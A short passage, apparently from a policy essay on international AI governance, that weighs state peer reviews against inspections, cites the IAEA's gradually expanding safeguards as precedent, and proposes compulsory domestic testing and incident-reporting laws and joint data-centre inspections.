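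A state that refuses to admit reviewers is also unlikely to admit inspectors, so the practical choice may be between a weak review now and a stronger system later. Reviews could help build that system by training experts and showing which requirements people can check. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They became much more extensive over the following decades, but this precedent is only partly reassuring because there may not be decades to develop oversight of AI.

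A government can make testing and incident reporting compulsory at home without waiting for a treaty. A review would work much better if it did, because reviewers cannot judge how well an authority enforces rules that companies are free to ignore. The 20 states could therefore require each member to pass such a law before its second review. Willing states could also try joint inspections of their largest data centres, where existing methods are good enough to be useful.
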